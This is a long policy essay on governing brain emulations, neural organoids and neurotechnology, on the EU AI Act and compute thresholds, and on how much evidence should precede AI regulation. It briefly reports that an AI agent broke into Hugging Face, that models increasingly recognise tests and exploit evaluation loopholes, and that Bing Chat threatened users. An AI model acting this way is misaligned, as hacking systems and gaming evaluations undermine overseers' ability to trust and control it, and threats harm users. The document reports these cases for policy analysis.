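Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* proposes the principle of analogy, under which researchers should assume that an emulated animal could have the same mental life as the animal it copies, and treat it accordingly. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* gives the example that if it is cruel to pinch a living animal's tail, it may be cruel to do the same to an emulation. Sandberg's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015) adds that we should err on the side of caution because we cannot know whether the emulation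 feels anything.

If a laboratory wanted to study how an emulated mouse walks after an injury, it would ask the same questions an ethics committee asks about living mice, such as whether the experiment is necessary, whether fewer animals would do, and how to limit their pain. Limiting pain might be easier than with a living mouse, because the laboratory could silence the simulated neurons that carry pain signals, without a drug's side effects, and stop the program if the mouse showed distress. An experiment on pain itself would need those neurons to stay active, and the laboratory should not do anything in it that a committee would forbid with a living mouse.

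The question is more serious because emulations are easy to copy. Suppose the laboratory replaces 100 living mice with an emulation that it runs 10,000 times. If the emulation has a 5 percent chance of being able to suffer, the expected number of painful runs is 500, five times the number of mice spared. The replacement reduces expected suffering only if that chance is below 1 percent.

One objection is that strict rules for emulations could harm living animals. A laboratory that faces the same paperwork either way has less reason to stop using mice, which almost certainly feel pain. The principle can accommodate this, because researchers following it allow for the possibility that an emulation suffers without treating it as certain. A committee could review both kinds of experiment and still prefer running an emulation once to using one living mouse.

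The principle also carries over any faults in the rules for living animals. Most countries place few restrictions on experiments with insects, so an emulated fly would get little protection. But those rules can change. Britain extended legal protection to octopuses, crabs and lobsters after a 2021 review used eight criteria to judge the evidence that they are sentient, meaning capable of feelings such as pain or pleasure. Jonathan Birch, the philosopher who led the review, argues that precautions for lab-grown brain tissue should be consistent with those for animals. If they are, better evidence about crabs would also improve the treatment of brain models.

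The number of neurons is a poor guide to which models deserve this care. Eugene Izhikevich simulated 100 billion neurons, more than a human brain has, but he connected them at random. Rodney Cotterill's CyberChild, a simulated infant, had just 21 neurons in each brain region. It worries Sandberg more than some far larger simulations do, because its many connected regions made it more like a whole organism.

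### Acting without knowing

Given this uncertainty, Sandberg advises getting more information where possible, hedging, and avoiding actions we might later regret. A laboratory could follow this advice by recording signs of distress, silencing pain neurons whenever this would not spoil the experiment, and storing a paused copy of a complex model instead of deleting it. Storage is cheap, and the laboratory can still delete the copy later.

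He also warns that people find it painful to reverse a decision that a system doesn't matter morally. A research group that calls its model "just a simulation" avoids extra work and awkward discussions when planning experiments. If evidence of suffering appears later, the group will have a motive to dismiss it, because accepting it would mean admitting that past experiments may have been cruel.

Protective categories can become entrenched too, since committees and campaigners would defend them. But the needless precautions with *E. coli* K-12 took up biologists' time, whereas if emulations were wrongly left unprotected, nobody could undo any suffering in experiments that had already taken place.

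### Consent, copying, stopping and ownership

Sandberg's paper also discusses human emulations, for which existing rules offer fewer analogies. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes an imaginary emulation called Emma, whom a company creates in the 2080s from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Engineers adjust her by trial and error until she can think coherently. They deceive her about where she is, erase her memories and alter her mind whenever she makes an undesirable choice. When she is ready, they sell the labour of her copies.

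Emma's volunteers consented to the scans, but none of them could consent on her behalf to what happened next. This problem could arise early, because the first human emulations may well combine data from many brains. If an emulation is of one person, that person may have agreed to everything in advance, but the emulation could change its mind once running. People in medical trials can withdraw at any time, but if an emulation withdrew from an experiment, somebody would still have to decide whether to keep it running, pause it or delete it.

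Emma's makers also create copies of her that run only long enough to solve part of a problem and report the answer. Philosophers could reasonably disagree about whether deleting such a copy kills someone or is more like losing an hour's memories. That might depend on how long the copy had been running, and no existing law on death or employment sets a threshold.

A stopped emulation might be restarted later if its owner keeps the data. Pausing an emulation in distress could therefore be humane, if someone has a duty to restart it once they can relieve the distress. Otherwise, the company that owns the computers would control whether the emulation ever ran again. *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022) treats this kind of vulnerability as a matter of institutional design more than individual ethics. That seems right for ownership, because even an owner who treats emulations well can sell the company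 to someone who doesn't.

The wrongs in the scenario don't depend on its extreme scale, since deceiving even one emulation or erasing its memory could be wrong. Emma goes through about ten million years of experience in just under two calendar years. At five times human speed, roughly the limit for current chips, this would take about a million copies running at once.

Bradley and Saad conclude that developers should delay such systems until they have resolved the ethical problems. They also see an advantage in discussing emulations now, because useful ones are not imminent and so nobody yet has an incentive to discount emulations' interests. Companies may already have that incentive with current AI systems. This is a good reason to write down principles before anyone has a financial stake in them.

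### Would emulation be safer if it came sooner?

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that emulation would broadly be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. If each emulation needs thousands of expensive chips, society will have time to respond while there are only a few emulations.

The AI chips of 2026 could run roughly 2,000 human emulations. Cheaper chips in the 2040s could run far more, which would leave much less time to pass new laws.

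This argument covers only one source of danger. If emulation came earlier, people would be less prepared for it and would know less about whether an emulation could suffer. Whether sooner is safer depends on whether institutions improve faster than computers, and on whether anyone uses the extra years to prepare. The argument is also hard to act on, because emulation research is short of data and deciding to hurry wouldn't provide it.

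Eckersley and Sandberg make a second, weaker prediction about the order of discoveries, which they call more dependent on the scenario. They suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. Presumably a varied group of emulated people would be less dangerous than a million copies of one person under one owner's control. But if the scans already exist when a breakthrough in neuroscience comes, emulation could arrive suddenly, which would make it hard to manage.

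Their argument about computer security matters more for current policy. If owners can reliably keep others from using their computers, emulation looks comparatively safe. If computing time is easy to steal, a criminal group or a hostile state could run emulations on other people's machines, and emulation would be more likely to destabilise relations between countries.

Whether researchers should publish their methods and software also depends on computer security. Publication lets outsiders find faults and makes it harder for one company or government to control the technology, but if computers are insecure, it also helps anyone who steals computing time. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open research because they see some reasons to think computers can be made secure. A laboratory cannot verify today how secure computers will be in the 2040s, but it should check its own security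 before storing anything that might one day run as a person.

### Could the research itself be harmful?

Some people who worry about advanced AI oppose emulation research even though they think a finished human emulation could be valuable. They argue that researchers will learn to reproduce parts of the brain, and some of the ways it learns, before they can emulate a whole one. If these partial results are powerful, AI developers will use them to build more capable systems, which may not share human values. The research would then do harm until it was almost complete, and most research programmes never get that far.

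Such results already attract some commercial interest. A neuroscientist at Flourish, a company reportedly funded with $500 million, wants to collect brain data to help discover the brain's core algorithm.

The argument's second step concerns safety. People hope that a copy of a human brain would have human values. But researchers can't record everything in a brain, so they may train a model to fill in the gaps. Training a system to perform well is easier than making it work as a person does. The result might behave like a particular human for thirty seconds and then gradually diverge as it learned in inhuman ways.

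Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* cites a discussion in which Randal Koene and Sandberg concluded that emulation might not help AI research very much. One reason is that someone could copy a brain without understanding its algorithms. This argument is strong for brain mapping, since a wiring diagram doesn't explain how neurons learn, but weaker for modelling, because current plans for emulating mammal brains rely on finding rules that predict a neuron's activity from its structure.

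Critics of emulation research accept that AI has so far taken little from neuroscience, and they attribute this to how little neuroscientists have understood yet. They may be right, so the past record can't settle whether emulation research would speed up AI. But AI is advancing quickly without help from neuroscience, and the few people who work on emulation probably have little effect on its pace unless they make an unusually important discovery.

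Salamon's *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* presents emulation as an unstable stage that might still help people build safe AI. Emulation can only help if it arrives before advanced AI makes it irrelevant. If a finished emulation would do ten times as much good as the partial results do harm, the research is worth doing only if it has more than a 10 percent chance of finishing in time. Human emulation is unlikely before the 2040s, so that chance could easily be too low to justify a project whose main purpose is to make AI safer. A project to understand epilepsy has other benefits to weigh against the harm.

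This gives funders a reason to distinguish between kinds of emulation research. Mapping a brain seems fairly safe, but a precise account of how human neurons learn should be reviewed before publication. Such reviews would conflict with the open research that Eckersley and Sandberg favour. Funders could reduce this conflict by keeping data and software open by default and asking for a review only when the results might substantially improve AI.

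### How organoid researchers are preparing

Neural organoids, brain tissue grown from human stem cells, already exist and raise some of the same questions. In November 2025, scientists, ethicists, lawyers, patient advocates and journalists met at Asilomar for three days to discuss them. According to the conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, an organoid can contain one to two million neurons, about as many as a bee's brain. Researchers also connect organoids into larger structures called assembloids and transplant organoids into animals.

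Current organoids are probably not sentient. They lack the connections between the thalamus and cortex that many scientists consider essential for consciousness in mammals, and they have no senses or body unless someone transplants them. But scientists have no agreed test for consciousness, and many now think bees may be sentient.

Participants wanted monitoring to begin while the risk is still theoretical. One working group pointed out that nobody knows how much organoid research is taking place, because there is no central record. Participants proposed comparing organoids with animals whose capacities are better known, and requiring an ethical review when organoids reach certain combinations of size, complexity and function. The main professional guidelines currently require researchers only to report work on organoids in a dish, however complex the organoids are.

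The working groups generally preferred guidance to binding regulation, and the Asilomar Conference report advises against premature prohibition. It recommends spending two to three years on a first draft of practical guidelines and a system for monitoring the field. The groups did not settle who should run this work, who would pay for it or how to get researchers to comply, though they suggested that journals and funders could make compliance a condition of publication or grants. Patient advocates at the meeting did not want research to slow down.

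In May 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids* reached a similar conclusion for Britain. The Human Tissue Act of 2004 doesn't cover organoids, because it excludes material that scientists create from human cells outside the body. The council judged that extending the law to them would be premature and disproportionate, because current organoids lack the complexity that might indicate sentience. It wanted the government to keep the question under review and to work out in advance how it might regulate such technologies.

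The Nuffield Council on Bioethics proposed a framework for recognising "sentience candidates", models complex enough that their possible sentience should be taken seriously. Models that reach that status could face a further compulsory ethical review. The council also recommended that institutions log every organoid project and that consent forms mention organoids where donors' tissue might realistically be used for them. By July, according to the British Neuroscience Association's *BNA helps shape national best practice for neural organoid research* (2026), interested organisations had met and agreed to form an alliance to write the guidance.

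In 2021, Heidt's *New Report Dissects Ethics of Emerging Human Brain Cell Models* reported that the US National Academies thought existing oversight was sufficient. Opinion shifted over the next five years. In that time, scientists have connected more organoids, kept some alive for years and found commercial uses for neural tissue. The company FinalSpark rents remote access to living neural cultures for about $1,000 a month, and its customers don't have to disclose how they use them.

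Emulation researchers could copy much of this approach, especially the log of projects, but they would have fewer ways to enforce it. An organoid scientist needs donated cells, and someone who transplants an organoid into a mouse needs approval for animal research. A programmer who downloads a brain map and runs a model of it may need nobody's permission. Enforcement would therefore have to come through grant conditions, journal policies and the terms for downloading brain maps, instead of through the tissue banks and ethics committees that enforce the rules for organoids.

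### Rules for neurotechnology

International bodies have also begun to write guidelines for neurotechnology, mainly devices that record or alter nervous system activity. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a non-binding recommendation whose nine principles include protecting personal brain data, assessing safety and watching for misuse. UNESCO's member states adopted a broader recommendation, also non-binding, in November 2025. It emphasises mental privacy, freedom of thought and informed consent.

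These recommendations mostly address devices that people use while alive, such as implants and headbands, but a detailed brain map comes from tissue preserved after death, when privacy law often gives much less protection. The EU's main data protection law, for example, doesn't cover the dead, though member states can add their own rules. If an archive held a complete human brain map in 2050, the donor's relatives might have no clear way to stop anyone from running it.

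Closing this gap is easier than settling the moral status of emulations. Brain banks already ask for consent, and they could add a question about emulation without deciding whether an emulation would be conscious. The OECD and UNESCO could also say that their principles on brain data apply to scans of the dead.

### Is it too early for legislation?

Between February and April 2026, researchers interviewed 29 experts on the governance of digital minds, meaning AI systems or other software that might be conscious. Almost all opposed legislation for now. A few had mixed views, with several of them favouring narrow measures, and one supported legislation of some kind. But everyone who discussed field-building and more research funding supported them, and all 25 who discussed international coordination among experts thought it was a good idea.

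The interviewers chose people whose work suggested they would have useful opinions, so the results don't represent lawyers, politicians or the public. People in a small field also have an interest in expanding it. Their opposition to legislation is better evidence than their support for funding, since some of them might have gained influence from a new law.

Doing research now and legislating later suits emulation, but for different reasons than it suits current AI. The main uncertainty about current AI systems is whether they could be conscious. The case for moral status would be stronger for a faithful emulation of a human brain, because it would copy more than a person's outward behaviour, though some philosophers would still deny that software can be conscious. The greater obstacle to legislating for emulations is practical, since legislators don't know what form emulations will take,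 how many there will be or who will control them.

Waiting could still fail if legislatures decide the question by accident. Several US states have considered bills that would prohibit legal personhood for AI systems, and some also declare that AI cannot be conscious. Utah passed a law against AI personhood in 2024. All 27 experts who discussed the bills had concerns about them, though many doubted the bills would have much effect.

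A broad definition of AI in such a law could also cover human emulations. Legislators who were thinking about chatbots would then have placed emulated people in the category that Sandberg fears is hard to leave. Supporters of waiting therefore have a reason to ask now for a narrow clause that excludes brain emulations from these bans or makes the bans expire. The clause would not grant emulations any rights, but would leave that decision to a legislature that was considering emulations specifically.

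### Guidelines that people could adopt today

Funders could already require anyone who plans to model a whole animal's brain to apply the principle of analogy. The researcher would explain how a committee would treat the same experiment on the living animal and record any differences. For most current models, this explanation would take a paragraph. A model of a small piece of mouse cortex, for example, needs no more protection than the tissue would get in a dish.

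Brain banks could ask donors separately whether researchers may map their brains, share the maps and use them in an emulation. Someone who wants to help cure dementia might agree to the first two and refuse the third. Donors should also be able to say whether they would accept an emulation built from many people's data, since they would have less control over it.

Research institutions could log emulation projects, as the Nuffield Council on Bioethics proposes for organoids. The log would record the species, the share of the brain emulated, what the model can learn and whether it controls a body. So few people work in the field that one or two staff could probably maintain an international log. Journals and companies could also agree not to call a model an upload or a whole-brain emulation until it has passed an independent test.

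Funders could also pledge not to fund running an emulation of an entire human brain until an independent group has reviewed the plan. The pledge could work even if "emulation" is vaguely defined, because the group can decide doubtful cases and nobody faces prison for guessing wrong. It wouldn't restrict any work that is possible now. But a wealthy individual or a government could ignore it, as He Jiankui ignored the statements on genome editing.

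Other rules depend on facts that nobody has yet.

| Rule | What its drafters would need to know |
|---|---|
| A threshold above which a brain model counts as sentient | Which features of a brain produce feelings, and whether software can have them |
| A licence for human emulation | How much biological detail makes a model an emulation |
| Voting and property rights for copies | How many copies one person could have, and how quickly they would become different people |
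| Limits on speed | How fast emulations can run, and what harm greater speed would cause |
| A duty to keep emulations running or stored | What this would cost, and whether a paused emulation can resume unharmed |

An independently verified mouse emulation would provide some of these facts. Researchers would learn how much detail is needed to emulate a mammal's brain, what the emulation costs to run and whether it can resume after a pause. They would still not know whether it felt anything. Legislators who wait for proof of feeling might never write the rules, so they will have to decide how much doubt is enough to justify protection.

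## What did AI rules written before today's systems achieve?

People wrote a great deal about governing AI before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and general-purpose models came into wide use. Their work is a test of early action: did each text still apply after the new systems arrived, did anybody use it, and did it prevent a harm or obstruct something useful? The first question is the easiest to answer but provides the weakest evidence, because a text may still apply only because it is vague.

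### Statements of principle

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, brought AI researchers to Asilomar, where biologists had discussed recombinant DNA in 1975. The resulting Asilomar AI Principles included a call for developers to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The signatories included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI. California's legislature endorsed the principles in a non-binding resolution in 2018.

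Most of the 23 principles still make sense for today's systems, largely because they contain no technical details. There is much less evidence that they changed what developers did. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that European officials were still warning in November 2026 that fierce competition was leading developers to release powerful models without enough safety testing. The principle on cutting corners did not define corner-cutting or specify who would decide whether a company had done it.

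Anna Jobin and colleagues counted 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines in 2019, 88 percent of them released after 2016. They found broad agreement on transparency, justice, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. This agreement could reflect a real consensus, or wording that ruled out very little. *Architecture Without an Architect?* supports the second interpretation by noting that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals.

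One experiment tested whether a code of ethics changes decisions. In 2018 Andrew McNamara and colleagues gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers a series of ethical dilemmas from their field. They told some of them to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society. This made no observable difference to their answers. The code covers more than AI, and people may decide differently at work than on a questionnaire, but the result suggests that publishing a guideline is not enough by itself.

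The principles that the OECD's member governments adopted in May 2019 had a more visible use, because the definition of an AI system that came with them spread much as a standard does. The OECD had to revise the definition in 2023, and EU legislators then followed the new wording closely in their own law, where it replaced the original draft's list of programming techniques.

Such agreements also had limited reach. According to *Architecture Without an Architect?*, the United Nations estimated in 2024 that only the G7 members were party to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while a hundred other states were party to none.

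The European Union provides the clearest example of a guideline leading to binding rules. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published guidelines for trustworthy AI, and more than 350 organisations took part in a trial of them. The Commission later based its proposed requirements for high-risk systems on this work. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, complained that industry pressure had softened its "red lines" into mere concerns, and called the result ethics washing. One of his red lines was social scoring, in which a government rates citizens by their behaviour. EU law now bans it, so in this case a weak guideline did not prevent a stronger rule.

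### Research on superintelligence

Some researchers were already considering far more capable systems. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020), a chapter first drafted in 2016, asks how governments should prepare for machines that greatly outperform human minds. It assumes for the sake of argument that such machines will arrive, without claiming to show that this is likely. It therefore avoids the mistake Nordmann accused other writers of making, which was to treat a hypothetical as fact.

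Bostrom and colleagues' "vector field" method is meant to be useful to people with different values. Suppose one official gives economic equality a weight of 2 out of 10 and another gives it 7. Bostrom and colleagues would ask whether superintelligence is a reason for both to move in the same direction, say to 3 and 8, without judging who is right. The officials would still disagree about equality but could agree that it should matter more than before. The method fails if superintelligence has a different implication for every ideology.

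Bostrom and colleagues applied this to a race between developers. Companies competing to be first might spend less on safety research, refuse to wait for tests, and reject methods of control that make their systems slower or more expensive. Since a disaster would be bad by almost anyone's values, people who disagree about much else have a reason to avoid such a race. European officials now have a similar worry, which suggests that Bostrom and colleagues chose a good problem. It doesn't show that the officials got the idea from their chapter, which cites earlier research on AI races.

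They also proposed judging an AI policy by how much good safety work it would lead to, a test that is usable today. Some of their other ideas are much harder to use. For example, they suggested that if states could not coordinate, it might help to have one actor powerful enough to stabilise the world. A government that adopted this as a policy would probably intensify the race, because every state would want to be that actor.

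The vector field method also indicates which way policy should move, but not how far. People who hope that superintelligence will extend their own lives have a reason to want it soon, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, while safety may require delay. A government cannot use the method to work out how many years of delay would be too many. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that turning their general aims into concrete policies would take further work.

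Some people connected to this research later gained more influence than the text did. Dafoe moved to Google DeepMind. The chapter's acknowledgements include Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. This fits Ord's view that early work is most valuable when it increases the labour available later, though these people might have taken the same jobs anyway.

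### A law about uses

The EU AI Act is the largest attempt to write binding AI rules early. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) addressed "specific uses of AI" and divided them into four levels of risk. The Commission wanted to ban a few uses, such as social scoring, and impose detailed duties on high-risk ones, such as software that screens job applicants. Chatbot providers would have to tell users that they were talking to a machine. Most other uses would face no new duties.

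This approach works if a regulator can tell what a product is for. A general-purpose model might screen job applicants for one customer and write birthday poems for another, and its developer might not know about either use. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) notes that the Commission's draft did not include these models. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament added them.

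*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) attributes this change to excitement over ChatGPT. That is mostly right, although a Council draft from November 2021 had already mentioned general-purpose systems, mainly to exclude them from the law. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes European policymakers as caught off guard by ChatGPT. Negotiators kept the four levels of risk and added a separate set of rules for general-purpose AI.

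*Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) dates the Council's agreed position to December 2022, Parliament's to June 2023, and their provisional deal to December 2023. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, a little over three years after the Commission proposed it.

Under the added rules, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Providers of the most advanced models must also address "systemic" risks, including cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical or biological incidents. These duties began in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

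### The first months of enforcement

In July 2026, just before these powers took effect, an AI agent running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, describes this as the kind of systemic risk that the Act was designed to address. The Act did not prevent the break-in. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the law through Parliament, complained that the EU found out from a company's blog post.

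On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. By November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, how the incidents had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

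Without the Act, the Commission would have relied much more on the companies' goodwill for answers. But Uuk also reports that an open letter urged the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, to issue fines or remove models from the market. By that point, enforcement had produced useful information but no known penalty.

The AI Office has modest resources for this task. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026) reports that the office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Writing the law early gave the EU time to build this capacity but did not guarantee that it would build enough.

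### Why the oldest duties are late

The detailed duties for high-risk uses, which were central to the 2021 proposal, still don't apply. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. For AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, the new date is 2 August 2028. The first of these duties will apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

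The Omnibus attributes the delay to missing national authorities and missing technical standards, which were supposed to set out how companies should comply. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point, although the deadline was the previous August.

The rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule, even though legislators thought of them later than the high-risk duties. They cover far fewer companies, and one European office enforces them. Their details are in a voluntary code of practice, which experts finished shortly before the rules took effect. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, but Meta refused. The high-risk duties depend on standards for many products and on authorities in every member state. Starting early on these duties helped little because so many other bodies had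 to act before anyone could apply them.

Legislators also disagreed about how to set the new dates. The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to begin six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards were ready, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The Commission's proposal set December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. The Council and Parliament rejected the link to standards and kept only those dates. Companies now know when to be ready, but the duties won't start sooner if the standards are finished early, and legislators will be tempted to postpone the duties again if the standards are late.

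The delay also lets more products avoid the rules. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already on the market on the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling recruitment software in November 2027 could keep selling the same version without meeting the new duties. Developers usually update their software, so many systems will probably come under the law eventually, but the exemption gives developers a reason to avoid major changes, including improvements.

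### What early drafting gained and cost

| Part of the Act | In the 2021 proposal? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on social scoring | Yes | February 2025 |
| Duty for chatbots to identify themselves | Yes | August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses | Yes | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | No | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Ban on AI for non-consensual sexual images | No | December 2026 |

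The duty for chatbots is the best example of an early rule that lasted. The Commission proposed it 19 months before ChatGPT was released, and applying it requires no knowledge of how a chatbot works.

The early draft also saved time on rules it did not contain. If the EU had started from nothing when ChatGPT appeared and had worked at the same pace, the law would have entered into force in about March 2026, and the Commission could not have fined providers of general-purpose models until 2028. Public alarm might have made legislators work faster, so the saving may be less than 19 months.

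The ban on AI for non-consensual sexual images shows the same benefit. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X over manipulated sexual images connected with its AI tool, Grok. The 2021 proposal had no ban on such systems, but legislators could add one to the Omnibus, which they were already negotiating. This timing fits Kingdon's idea of a policy window and helps explain the speed of the change. The ban began to apply on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

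Some of the burden came from duties that proved harder to meet than legislators had expected. The European Union acknowledged that delays in issuing standards and setting up authorities had made compliance more burdensome than planned. It also weakened the requirement that nearly all companies that provide or use AI make sure their staff understand it. These companies now only have to take measures to support that understanding. The evidence for these changes came partly from companies, which stood to gain from lighter duties, but the missing standards were a real problem.

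The Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of them were due to apply. Companies that had spent money to be ready on time gained little over those that had bet on a delay, which may make the next deadline less believable. Nobody can yet say whether the high-risk duties will prevent harm, because no company has had to follow them.

### Thresholds in training compute

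Legislators wanted to identify the most capable models early, so they chose a test based on training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that governments use training compute as a stand-in for capability and risk. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and smaller projects avoid the extra burden.

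The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A provider can try to rebut this, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk if it is unusually capable. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts that any such threshold is imperfect, because most risks rise gradually and regulators have to rely on what they can measure.

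A common rough estimate of the calculations needed to train a model is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. DeepSeek's V3, the cheaply trained model underlying its leading reasoning system, used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a third of the EU threshold, yet the reasoning system came close to the best American ones of early 2025.

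Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers who trained models above it had to report to the government on their training and safety tests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the order also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, if their internal connections were fast enough. A cluster running at that speed would reach the training threshold in about 12 days.

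In January 2024 the White House announced that it had begun requiring these reports. President Trump revoked the order a year later, on his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had completed a permanent reporting rule. Winter and Bullock thought that rule would burden companies very little, but this did not prevent the revocation. The order was quick both to issue and to revoke because neither step needed a vote in Congress.

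Training-compute thresholds remain in EU law and in state laws in California and New York, but a fixed threshold becomes outdated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the compute used for the most advanced models doubles about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in 20 months, so a threshold that covers only the leading developers will soon cover many others.

Better algorithms cause the opposite problem, because they reduce the compute needed for a given capability. A 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues put the halving time for language models at about eight months. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁵ calculations would take only 10²⁴ a little over two years later, and a model with that capability would fall below the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that the Commission can update the EU threshold without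 a new law, and suggests using capability tests to set it. Raising the threshold would deal with the first problem but make the second worse, so the Commission also needs its power to designate individual models.

The thresholds also don't count inference, the computing a model does when people use it. Developers can often improve a model's answers by giving it more time to reason, without training it further. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that every threshold it surveyed applied only to training. It calls training thresholds "necessary" but "not sufficient". "Necessary" may be too strong, since regulators could instead test models to decide which ones to regulate, though they would have to wait until a model existed.

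Regulators also depend on developers to report their own compute. None of the systems that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* examined had an independent technical way to check the figures. A developer that understated its compute could avoid the extra EU duties unless a whistleblower reported it or the AI Office noticed that the model was too capable for the declared figure. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit would have the same weakness.

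## How much evidence should governments wait for before regulating advanced AI?

Governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 commissioned a scientific review of general-purpose AI. Its first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), called the timing problem an "evidence dilemma". AI can improve suddenly, so officials may have to decide what to do before researchers know much about the risks. Precautions based on thin evidence may prove useless or unnecessary. But waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, and by then some harms might be impossible to prevent.

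*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures. That danger is smaller for rules that are easy to reverse.

Waiting for more evidence helps only if the evidence improves, and some of it is becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Developers could therefore miss a dangerous capability before releasing a model.

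Governments that wait for good evidence can act too late. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* gives the example of border closures in a pandemic, which work best while officials still know little about the disease.

Some developers have already acted without conclusive evidence. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies accepted a low standard of proof for a precaution that still let them release the models, but they might have demanded stronger evidence before cancelling a release.

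### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani, an AI researcher at Stanford, and sixteen colleagues called for AI policy based on science. They argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence for a risk before adopting policies that commit them heavily. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard can keep governments from getting the evidence they need.

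Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to release. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat produced threats against some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers also advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court. Unless the law requires a record, a regulator may later find that none exists.

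A good safety record is also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think this success led engineers to neglect warnings. If every flight had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, the chance of nine successes in a row would still have been 39 percent.

Casper and colleagues also warn that industries use demands for evidence to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regard the demand for scientific proof as a formula for inaction. They complain that the 2024 article did not list company ties held by five of its seventeen authors.

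A conflict of interest doesn't make an argument wrong, and Bommasani has since moved closer to his critics. In 2025 he and a larger group published an expanded version that disclosed its authors' company ties and acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had exploited uncertainty. The group wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more safety information, monitor harms after release, and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith.

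Casper and colleagues reach similar recommendations by distinguishing two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation governs how they work, for example by requiring them to register a model or report an accident. They accept that limited knowledge can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but think this lack of knowledge makes process regulation more urgent. They list 15 measures that would produce evidence. In February 2025 the United States had only one in place, a government institute for AI safety.

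So both groups support rules meant to produce evidence, and a simple calculation shows why such rules need less proof than a ban. Suppose a possible harm would cost 100 units. A reporting rule that costs 1 unit and would help people avoid half the harm is worth having if the chance of harm is above 2 percent. A ban that costs 40 units and would prevent all of it is worth having only if the chance is above 40 percent. A government could therefore have enough evidence for the reporting rule and far too little for the ban.

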